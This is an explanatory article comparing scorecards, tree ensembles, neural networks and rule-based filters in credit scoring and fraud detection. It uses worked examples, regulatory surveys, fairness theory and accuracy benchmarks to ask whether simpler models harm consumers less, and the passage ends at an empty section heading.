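# Do simpler models cause less harm in credit and fraud decisions?

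## Scorecards, tree ensembles, deep models and the harms they can cause

Credit scoring uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely that person is to default, or fail to repay a loan. Fraud detection applies the same idea to payments and accounts, and a bank stops a transaction if it seems too likely to be dishonest. Formulas for scoring borrowers go back at least to 1941, when David Durand published one. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how it gave points for each year of age between 20 and 50, for work in certain sectors such as banking, and for assets such as a bank account, and gave women more points than men. Today's tools range from short lists of fixed rules and formulas much like Durand's to programs that combine hundreds of decision trees or pass a customer's payment history through a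 neural network.

Many people assume that the simpler tools are safer for consumers, and this assumption has reached lawmaking. The European Central Bank (ECB) has proposed that logistic regression, the standard method behind credit formulas, should generally not count as a high-risk AI system in credit scoring. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB's reasons are that the method is transparent and that banks have long experience with it.

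People expect simple models to cause less harm because an auditor can see whether the model contains a variable it should not, anyone with a calculator can check its output, and a lender can tell a refused applicant which factor counted most against them. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026), which still calls logistic regression the "workhorse" of credit risk modelling, adds that lenders using more flexible models usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Such an explanation can describe the model well overall and still be wrong about the one decision an applicant wants to understand.

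These are good reasons to think that people can inspect simple models, but inspection may not prevent harm. Durand's formula was very easy to read, and it scored people by sex.

### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a credit model that adds up points for a few applicant characteristics. The lender usually sets the points by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

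Here p is the predicted chance of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the repayment records of past borrowers most probable.

A scorecard might use only two facts about an applicant, whether she recently missed a payment and whether she uses most of her credit card limit. If the starting value b₀ is −3 and the weights are 0.8 for a missed payment and 1.2 for high card use, an applicant with neither has z = −3 and a predicted default risk of 4.7%. A missed payment alone raises z to −2.2 and the risk to 10.0%. High card use alone raises the risk to 14.2%. An applicant with both has z = −3 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1 and a predicted risk of 26.9%.

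Lenders normally rescale the weights into round points. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds of default, the missed payment lowers the score by 23 points and high card use lowers it by 35. For a numerical variable such as income, the modeller divides the range into bands and gives each band a value. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) describes the usual value, the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the band's share of all good borrowers to its share of all defaulters. A band that holds 10% of the good borrowers and 30% of the defaulters gets ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.1. An auditor can look up the number from each step.

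The scorecard is clear but rigid. In the example, a missed payment multiplies every applicant's odds of default by about 2.2. If missed payments barely raise the odds for people with low card balances but raise them sharply for people with high ones, this scorecard cannot represent the difference unless the modeller notices it and adds a term by hand.

### The same applicant in other models

A tree ensemble combines hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether card use exceeds 80% of the limit, and assigns a value to each final group. In a random forest, each tree grows separately from a random sample of past loans and a random selection of facts, and the lender can use the share of trees that predict default as a risk score. If 140 of 500 trees predict default for the applicant with both flags, her score is 28%. In gradient boosting,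 the trees grow in sequence, each fitted to the earlier trees' errors. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for gradient boosting.

Suppose a boosted model also starts from −3. Its first tree might add 0.02 for an applicant with only a missed payment and 0.10 for one with both a missed payment and high card use. After 300 trees, the additions might total 0.2 for a missed payment alone, 1.0 for high card use alone and 2.2 for both. The model has learned the extra effect of the combination without anyone specifying it. But it has no single number for the effect of a missed payment, because that effect depends on the rest of the application.

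A neural network can produce a similar result in a different way. It consists of layers of nodes, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a signal, often only when the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, we could add a node to the scorecard that sums the two flags, subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This gives 0 for an applicant with one flag and 1 for an applicant with both. If the node's weight is 0.5, the applicant with both flags moves from z = −1 to z = −0.5. A single node like this is easy to interpret, but a deep model, which has several layers, may have thousands or millions of weights, and its internal signals need not match any idea that a loan officer would recognise. Deep models include transformers, which can process a long sequence of transactions rather than a short list of facts.

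A rule-based filter is a list of conditions written by people rather than learned from data, and it doesn't produce a probability. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past six months, or a bank might block any payment above £1,000 to a new payee from a new device. The table shows how each tool would treat the same four applicants, using invented weights.

| Applicant | Scorecard | Boosted trees | Small neural network | Rule: refuse after a missed payment |
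|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 10.0% | 5.7% | 10.0% | Refuse |
| High card use only | 14.2% | 11.9% | 14.2% | Approve |
| Both flags | 26.9% | 31.0% | 37.8% | Refuse |

The rule is the easiest of the four to read, but it refuses the applicant with a 10.0% risk and approves the one with a 14.2% risk.

Some lenders and researchers combine the types. Medina-Olivares and colleagues add a neural network to a logistic formula and constrain it to capture only what the formula misses. Kanziga and colleagues add boosted trees to a scorecard and then measure how much of each person's prediction came from the scorecard. If the scorecard gives 26.9% and the trees add 5 percentage points, the scorecard's share is 0.269/0.319, or 84%. On data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, they found that rural people were 18 percentage points more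 likely than urban people to be in the group whose predictions depended most on the trees. People with primary schooling or less were 32 points more likely to be in that group than people with more schooling. So a lender's model may be more opaque for some customers than for others. However, the data recorded who had a bank account, not who defaulted, and the measure is biased towards calling low predictions opaque. If the trees added the same 5 points to a 4.7% prediction, the scorecard's share would fall to 49%. Groups with a low predicted chance of having an account would therefore be counted as opaque partly because their predictions are low.

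### Which models lenders run

Surveys of AI in finance show that firms use tree ensembles much more than deep models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported AI uses. Transformer-based models came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and single decision trees. These figures include uses from cybersecurity to human resources, and retail banking accounted for only 11% of all uses, so they do not show the share of lending decisions made with each type of model.

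*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on ECB workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Tree-based models dominated in both tasks, while neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. According to the annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none of the banks used generative AI for either purpose, and many ran new models alongside older tools. The ECB warns against generalising from this small sample. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the large euro-area banks that reported doing so. Ten used it for fraud detection, about 26% of those reporting that use. These shares imply that, of the roughly 110 banks under ECB supervision, about 15 use AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection.

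Generative AI has spread quickly since then, but mostly in other parts of the business. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) ranks it above conventional supervised learning in reported use, with internal tasks such as process automation and data visualisation ranked highest.

Scorecards rarely appear in these counts because many surveys do not treat them as AI. Singh and colleagues note that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counted as AI under the EU's AI Act. Experian's *The ML divide in credit risk* (2025), for which the consultancy Forrester surveyed 1,195 decision makers, classed XGBoost as machine learning but excluded scorecards by definition, so it cannot measure how many lenders still depend on them. Indirect evidence suggests that most do. Kanziga and colleagues write that logistic regression became the industry standard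 by the 1990s and that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. In the United States, FinRegLab's *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets* (2021) described lenders as slower to adopt machine learning for underwriting, the decision whether to lend, than for other financial tasks.

### Counting errors

A model's predictions cause harm only when a lender or bank acts on them. The cut-off is the predicted risk above which the lender refuses an applicant or the bank stops a transaction. Textbook classifiers often use a cut-off of 50%, but the two-flag scorecard would then approve everyone, since its highest prediction is 26.9%. With a cut-off of 20%, it refuses only people with both flags. If the predictions are accurate, about 27 of every 100 people it refuses would have defaulted, and the other 73 are wrongful refusals because they would have repaid.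 Among 1,000 approved applicants with neither flag, about 47 will default, and those are bad approvals. Lowering the cut-off reduces bad approvals but increases wrongful refusals, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

In fraud detection, the matching error is the false alarm, an honest customer or payment treated as fraud. Because fraud is rare, false alarms can far outnumber the frauds caught. Suppose 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. It stops 800 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, so about 93% of the payments it stops are honest.

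"False positive" means different things in these sources. Valdrighi and colleagues treat default as the positive class, so a false positive is a good payer marked as a defaulter, which leads to a wrongful refusal. A summary of FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a 2025 study by the US research non-profit, uses the phrase for the opposite mistake, approving someone who goes on to default. When the banks in the ECB workshops reported fewer false positives in fraud detection, they meant fewer false alarms. A reader who compares false-positive rates across these sources without checking the definitions can get the conclusion backwards.

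Researchers usually compare models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two defaulters have predicted risks of 26.9% and 10.0%, and three good borrowers have 4.7%, 4.7% and 14.2%. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC is more informative than accuracy when defaults are rare. In the Home Credit dataset, a public collection of 300,000 loans that Valdrighi and colleagues use, 6.7% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right 93.3% of the time. But AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it would stay the same if every risk were halved, although a lender who set interest rates from those numbers would get them badly wrong.

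The adverse impact ratio compares groups: one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Take two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Neither flag | Missed payment only | High card use only | Both flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 15 | 25 |

With the cut-off at 20%, the scorecard approves 90 people in group A and 75 in group B, a ratio of 0.83. With the cut-off at 12%, it approves 80 and 60, and the ratio falls to 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated 0.80 as a warning line, and lenders often use it too. Here the ratio fell below that line with no change to the scorecard's formula. A low ratio does not by itself establish disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. The place of disparate impact in US lending law has recently changed.

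### What can go wrong for the consumer

An applicant who is wrongly refused loses a loan that she would have repaid. This is also the error lenders are least able to notice, because they never see how a refused applicant would have behaved. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that models are therefore trained only on people whom earlier models or loan officers accepted, and that people without a banking history, often from disadvantaged groups, are poorly represented in the data. Methods that try to guess the missing outcomes are called reject inference.

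Over-lending means approving loans that borrowers can't repay. The lender loses money, and the borrower can end up with fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit file, so a model that approves more people is not necessarily better for them.

Lenders also use scores to set prices. On a one-year loan of £1,000, a lender that recovers nothing after default must charge a borrower with a 4.7% risk of default about £50 in interest to break even, before its other costs. At a 14.2% risk, it must charge about £165. Someone whose file overstates her card use may get her loan but pay more than three times as much for the risk, with no refusal to alert her to the error.

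Fraud detection harms customers by freezing their money. A bank may stop one card payment, which the customer can clear up in a minute by text message, or lock the account that holds her wages, which can leave her unable to pay rent. Any count of false alarms includes both without distinguishing between them.

The last harm is having no way to correct a mistake, which makes each of the others worse. Contestability is a consumer's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected in time. If a bank takes six weeks to unlock an account it locked by mistake, the customer can't use that money to pay rent due in the first week.

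### Transparency and deployment context

Model transparency and deployment context are easy to confuse. Model transparency is how well a person can understand, from the model itself, why it gave a particular output. Deployment context is everything around the model: the input data, the cut-off, any human review, the notice to the consumer, the route of appeal, and what happens to the consumer in the meantime.

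How simple a model is and how a company treats the people it scores can vary independently. The FICO score, which US lenders use widely, is a readable scorecard based on five familiar kinds of information, including payment history and the share of available credit in use. Its formula is proprietary, however, so applicants cannot use it to calculate their own scores. A bank could use a deep model that nobody can fully interpret and still tell customers immediately when it stops a payment, have a person speak to them by phone within the hour, and release the money unless that person finds evidence of fraud.

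If a credit bureau wrongly records a missed payment for the applicant with high card use, who has never missed one, her estimated risk rises from 14.2% to 26.9% under the scorecard and from 11.9% to 31.0% under the boosted trees. With a 20% cut-off, the lender would refuse her under either model. The lender can see directly from the scorecard that the missed payment tipped the decision, whereas with the trees it would need a post-hoc method such as LIME or SHAP. Kanziga and colleagues cite evidence that the results of such methods can shift materially after small changes to the input. But the scorecard's advantage helps her only if the lender tells her the reason, the bureau corrects the record, and the lender looks at her application again.

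Transparency also depends on who built the model. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI applied some explainability method, yet 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used or planned to use, largely because outside suppliers had built it. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. Suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024. A scorecard whose vendor does not disclose how it works may be less transparent to a lender than a tree ensemble the lender's own staff built.

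Human review also varies. Banks told the ECB that AI supported human decisions on credit, although they sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. They also said that investigators followed up fraud alerts. The ECB did not assess these claims. Banks disagreed about what keeping a "human in the loop" meant. At some banks, it meant only that someone would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked.

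## What theory says about simple models and fairness

If a scorecard predicted defaults as accurately as a tree ensemble, a lender would have little reason to choose the ensemble, which is harder to check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is a leading argument that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones in high-stakes decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret because a company owns it. By this definition, the FICO score is a black box because its formula is unpublished, even though people could follow it.

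### The case for interpretable models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for income or the number of missed payments. On such data, she writes, logistic regression and short lists of rules often perform about as well as boosted trees or neural networks once an analyst has prepared the data. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by examining the models to find and fix problems in the data.

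Her other main argument is about post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, an applicant cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said the tool was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. A lender that relied on an explanation fitted this way could tell an applicant that her postcode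 counted against her when the model had used only her income and debts.

Rudin adds that complicated models leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 10% of forms with ten inputs. This applies only partly to credit, because lenders take much of their data from credit bureaus instead of typing it in, though bureau records can be wrong too.

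She concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies can profit from secrecy. She suggests a possible mandate that would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She mentions credit scoring as a possible target. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

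Researchers got a chance to test these ideas on credit data in 2018, when the company behind the FICO score released records of applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their property. It asked entrants to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that Rudin worked on. The model sorts 23 facts about an applicant into 10 groups, such as delinquency, and gives points for each fact much as a scorecard does. For example, a risk estimate of 63 or below from an outside source adds 1.799 points, and an estimate above 80 subtracts 1.094. The logistic formula turns each group's points into a probability of default. The model then takes a weighted sum of the 10 probabilities and applies the formula again to get the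 final risk. Over five random splits of the data, its average accuracy matched that of other common methods.

IBM's entry was even simpler. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes it as two rules with three conditions each. The entry was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. It also won first place in an evaluation in which data scientists read the explanations and tried to predict the model's output.

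These results support Rudin, but the dataset suited simple models. Every column had a clear meaning, and about half of the borrowers had defaulted, a far higher share than most lenders see. The outside risk estimate is itself a score, so a person could follow all of Chen and colleagues' model without learning how that score was calculated. A gap of two percentage points means 200 more mistaken predictions for every 10,000 applicants. The challenge was about prediction and explanation, so its results don't show which groups of people the mistakes affect.

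### When an equally accurate simple model should exist

Searching for an accurate simple model can be slow, so it would help to know in advance whether one is likely to exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, approach this by considering every model that is almost as good as the best one. In their notation, the set contains each model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

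where L is the model's error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a small tolerance. They call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If the set is large, there are many different ways to predict almost equally well, and one of them may be simple.

Suppose 1% of the models in a complex class are good, and the simple models are a random sample of 500 from that class. The chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If only one model in 100,000 is good, the simple class will almost certainly not contain one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real scorecards are not a random sample of complex models, so they prove a version of the result that doesn't assume random sampling. That version requires a smooth measure of error and a simple class spread widely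 enough that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

A lender cannot check whether the guarantee applies, because it depends on how models would perform on the whole population, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that the set of good models is probably large, and that it is worth searching for a simple one: several standard methods perform about equally well on the same data.

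*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason to expect this in lending. It links noisy outcomes to a larger share of good models. Across 19 datasets, that share was larger among shallow decision trees and small linear models than among more complex models. Loan repayment is noisy because two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes, for example if one later loses a job.

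### Why simplifying can hurt a disadvantaged group

Two equally accurate models can refuse different people, so an accurate simple model may still be unfair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that in a certain setting every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and fairer.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits a fixed share from the top. Applicants belong to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. Two people with the same features are equally good prospects whatever their group, but the features that go with good outcomes are less common in group D. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short decision trees and rules that drop variables both work this way.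 Efficiency is the average quality of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

An example from their paper, adapted here to lending with numbers added, shows both of their results. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and D, and money for 740 loans. People with both a steady income and a clean repayment record nearly always repay, and everyone else nearly always defaults. In group A, 90% have a steady income and 80% have a clean record, compared with 10% and 20% in group D. If the two features are independent within each group, 720 people in group A and 20 in group D have both.

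| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group D | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 666 | 74 | 548 |
| Income and record | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Income only, but group D applicants with both features go first | 661 | 79 | 549 |
| Income and group membership | 740 | 0 | 592 |

The income-only rule ties 1,000 people at the top, so the lender must choose among them at random. A rule that uses both features identifies every good borrower but cuts group D's loans from 74 to 20, so a fully detailed model can be less equitable than a simple one. The third rule beats the income-only rule on both measures by ranking the strongest people in group D ahead of everyone else in the tie.

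The general proof similarly shows that some small change of this kind is always possible, such as moving up a group D applicant who is better than her cell's average or moving down a group A applicant who is worse. So the theorem proves that a better complex rule exists, but not that the complex model a lender would actually fit is better. The improved rule may also need to treat people differently by group, as the third rule does. US lenders generally may not use race or sex this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow it partly because an analysis of what is lost under such a ban has to include the option.

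The last row illustrates their other result, that simplifying a rule can give a lender a reason to discriminate. When the lender sees both features, group membership doesn't help it predict repayment, because people with the same features are equally likely to repay. When it sees only income, a steady earner from group A has an 80% chance of repaying and one from group D has a 20% chance. Using group membership then raises the number of loans repaid from 548 to 592, but group D gets no loans.

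These results require group D's disadvantage to be consistent, meaning that the ratio of group A to group D applicants rises at every step up in quality. A lower average for group D is not enough, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case with that property where no rule improves on a particular simple one. The results also require that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average quality, and that each cell's score is its true average. A linear formula breaks the last condition, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. The results therefore cover a short decision tree but not an ordinary scorecard.

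Their measure of equity also suits college admissions better than lending. Of the 74 people in group D who get loans under the income-only rule, about 15 repay and 59 default. When the rule uses both features, 20 get loans and nearly all repay. Counting approvals makes the income-only rule look better for group D, even though it leaves many more of the group's members with debts they cannot pay.

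### When more detail admits people and when it refuses them

Lenders usually approve everyone below a risk cut-off instead of a fixed share of applicants, so adding detail to a model can change how many people get loans. For example, a cell of 100 applicants with little credit history (a "thin file") might include 80 people from group B and 20 from group A, with half of each group low risk. The lender's cut-off is 5%, and its simple model assigns everyone in the cell the same average risk. A more complex model adds income data, which separates the low-risk half from the high-risk half.

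| Default rates in the two halves | Average risk | Approved by simple model | Approved with income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 18% | 10% | None | 50, of whom 40 are from group B |
| 1% and 7% | 4% | All 100 | 50, of whom 40 are from group B |

In the riskier cell, the simple model refuses everyone. Adding income data leads to the approval of 50 people, 49 of whom will repay. In the safer cell, the simple model approves everyone, and adding the same data leads to the refusal of 50 people. Three or four of them would have defaulted, but the other 46 or 47 are wrongly refused. The effect of adding income data depends on which side of the cut-off the pooled group was on.

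Suppose the lender also has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B with long credit histories, and approves them all. With income data, it approves 90 of the 100 people in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Without income data, the ratio is 0.25 if the thin-file cell is the riskier one and 1.0 if it is the safer one. An auditor who looked only at the complex model would see 0.67 in both cases and could not tell whether the model had helped or hurt group B.

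If the lender had money for only 50 thin-file loans, income data would help even in the safer cell, because the lender could pick the 50 people with a 1% risk. With the simple model, it would pick 50 at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result holds the number of approvals fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when a lender keeps its cut-off and changes its model. Finding that out requires loan records, such as the mortgages that Fuster and co-authors studied.

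### Should regulators require simple models?

Rudin's mandate would apply only where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers the harder case, in which simplicity reduces accuracy and the lender and its regulator want different things. The regulator might care more than the lender about approval gaps between groups, or about losses in a recession. The regulator can examine the effects of only a few variables, not a whole complex model.

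The regulator has two options. It can limit the lender to a simple formula with those few variables, which gives it full control. Or it can allow a complex model and set rules for a simple summary of it, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on the few variables. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, the summary works better for the regulator exactly when

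min E[(f − f* − β·x)²] < min E[(f* − β·x)²]

Here f is the lender's ideal prediction, f* is the regulator's, x is the list of variables the regulator can examine, and each side uses the weights β that minimize it. The left side is the part of the disagreement between f and f* that these few variables do not capture. The right side is the accuracy the regulator loses by using a simple formula for everything. Requiring simple models therefore makes sense if they lose little accuracy, or if the disagreement is large and hard to describe with a few variables.

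It also matters which variables the regulator examines. Suppose a lender treats an existing home equity credit line as a good sign, because it is one in normal times, while the regulator worries that it is a bad sign in a recession. The regulator will miss this disagreement if it examines only how the model uses past defaults, but it can correct the problem if it examines the effect of the credit line. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation of such a variable's effect "targeted", as opposed to one that summarises the model's overall behaviour.

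They tested the options on a sample of about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple model was a linear regression with five. Applicants whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85% were approved. The approval gap is the approval rate for non-minority applicants minus the rate for minority applicants.

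| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with rules for a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with rules for a targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |

The simple model had a much smaller gap than the complex model with no oversight (the first two rows), but both supervised complex models had a smaller gap than the simple model and predicted more accurately. To supervise a model, the regulator finds how strongly the lender's scores depend on each of the five variables, replaces those weights with its own, and leaves the rest of the model alone. For example, it cut the weight on the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent from 0.256 to 0.143.

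A related test assumed a good economy in which a group of recently rejected applicants would all have repaid. The simple model also made more mistakes of both kinds in this test, approving 63% of the people who defaulted and 88% of those who repaid. The unrestricted complex model approved 53% and 90%, respectively.

The comparison is informative even if no regulator supervises lenders this way, but its assumptions favor supervision. The theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, and the test assumes that the regulator can enforce exact weights. The test also relies on race and ethnicity inferred from names and addresses, and a scorecard with more than five variables might have done better.

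### When applicants know the rule

People can game a rule that they can read. A fraudster who learns that a bank blocks payments above £1,000 to a new payee from a new device can send £999. Rudin replies that gaming usually points to a badly designed system, and that raising a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This argument is convincing for a variable such as paying bills on time, but less so for one that merely correlates with repayment.

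Some digital lenders use variables of that kind, such as how often a person calls or texts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) tested what happens when people know how such a model works. They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the formula. When they disclosed it, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

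They also designed a formula that anticipates gaming. They paid people to change particular behaviours and measured how hard each was to fake. Suppose a formula gives a person a reward of β for each extra text, and sending m extra texts takes ½cm² in effort. She will send β/c extra texts, so doubling the reward doubles the faking and doubling c halves it. The new formula therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. Disclosing it reduced performance by only about 8%.

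The experiment paid rewards instead of making loans, so nobody risked a default or a refusal, and the percentages may not apply to credit. But participants found it easier to change simple measures, such as the average length of their calls, than complex ones, such as how much the length varied. If a lender discloses its formula, the variables that are easiest to explain to applicants may therefore also be the easiest for them to fake.

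## Tests of accuracy on credit and fraud data

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on their predicting about as well as complex ones. Researchers test this with benchmarks. They hold back some records from a set of past loans, fit many kinds of model to the rest, and compare how well each model ranks the held-back borrowers. The gap between logistic regression and the best alternative estimates how much accuracy a lender gives up by keeping a logistic regression scorecard.

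### Credit benchmarks since 2015

In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015), Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues reviewed nearly 50 earlier studies and found that they used 1.9 datasets on average, many with only a few hundred loans. They also warned that researchers tend to know their own new method better than the methods they compare it with, and to tune it more carefully. They tested 41 methods on eight datasets. Kanziga and colleagues summarise the result as a consistent gain of 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05) for ensembles.

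Deep models did not extend that lead at first, and boosted trees remained the strongest models on ordinary tables of applicant data. Gunnarsson and co-authors argued in 2021 that deep learning would help lenders mainly by letting them use new kinds of data, such as text, according to a review by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*.

Baesens and colleagues then ran a new benchmark of 33 methods on 14 datasets, with 1,000 to 532,428 records and default rates of 6.7% to 40%. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits each dataset into five parts and tests each method on every part after fitting it to the other four.

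The newest models tested were tabular foundation models, and TabPFN-3 performed best among them. These models are transformers that developers train in advance, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives the model a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the model predicts the new outcomes in one pass without changing its weights.

| Model | Type | AUC | Defaulters caught | Good borrowers wrongly flagged |
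|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.764 | 67.5% | 29.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 65.5% | 30.5% |
| T2G-Former | Deep model | 0.749 | 66.0% | 31.0% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.747 | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 0.739 | 64.8% | 32.7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 | 72.6% | 41.5% |
| Logistic regression | Scorecard method | 0.715 | 64.8% | 36.7% |

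All figures are averages over the 14 datasets. The last two columns use the cut-off that gave each model its best F1 score, which balances the share of defaulters the model catches against the share of flagged people who default. The final column is calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defaulters caught and the share of good borrowers passed.

CatBoost's AUC is 0.035 higher than that of logistic regression. The last column shows the effect on applicants more clearly. Among 1,000 applicants with the benchmark's average default rate of 22%, a lender that refused everyone flagged would wrongly refuse about 286 people with logistic regression and 238 with CatBoost. Each model would catch about 145 of the 221 defaulters, so the more complex model would spare about 48 people a wrongful refusal at almost no cost to the lender.

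AUC does not measure how many applicants a model would wrongly refuse at a given cut-off. XGBoost ranks borrowers slightly better than logistic regression, but at its chosen cut-off it would wrongly refuse about 324 of the same 1,000 applicants, while catching more defaulters. The balance between wrongful refusals and missed defaulters depends on the cut-off, and a lender could choose a different one with any of these models.

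### How much of the gap comes from simplicity?

The logistic regression in this benchmark differed from a scorecard. Baesens and colleagues used standardised numbers for variables such as income, where a scorecard uses bands. On the datasets with the most variables, including one with 2,986 per borrower, they also compressed the variables into at most 99 combinations, which makes computation easier but would leave a loan officer unable to explain any of the weights.

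Grouping input values into bands does not always make logistic regression as accurate as boosted trees. Kanziga and colleagues tested a logistic regression with bands on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Its AUC was about 0.72, compared with 0.775 for XGBoost. Their hybrid of scorecard and boosted trees reached 0.776, so the trees captured predictive patterns that the scorecard missed.

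The benchmark's 33 methods also leave out the interpretable models that Rudin recommends, such as the two-layer points model that she and her colleagues built for the FICO challenge. The gap of 0.035 is therefore the accuracy lost by using plain logistic regression, which is what most lenders use, and an interpretable model that allowed a few interactions might lose less. Many different methods score between 0.74 and 0.75, so by Semenova and colleagues' reasoning it is worth searching for a simpler model of similar accuracy.

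The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13 of them. But when Baesens and colleagues compared the best model of each type, 14 datasets were too few to show a statistically significant difference between CatBoost, T2G-Former and logistic regression.

Logistic regression predicted default rates most accurately, and errors in these rates affect both prices and refusals. Averaged over the datasets, its predicted rate was within 0.08 percentage points of the real one. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by 1.42 points on average, while CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many. If a lender refuses anyone above a fixed predicted risk, using TabPFN-3 unadjusted would lead it to approve some people it meant to refuse, and using CatBoost unadjusted would lead it to refuse some it meant to approve.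 Lenders who check for these errors can correct them by rescaling the model's predictions against recent outcomes.

### Small portfolios and rare defaults

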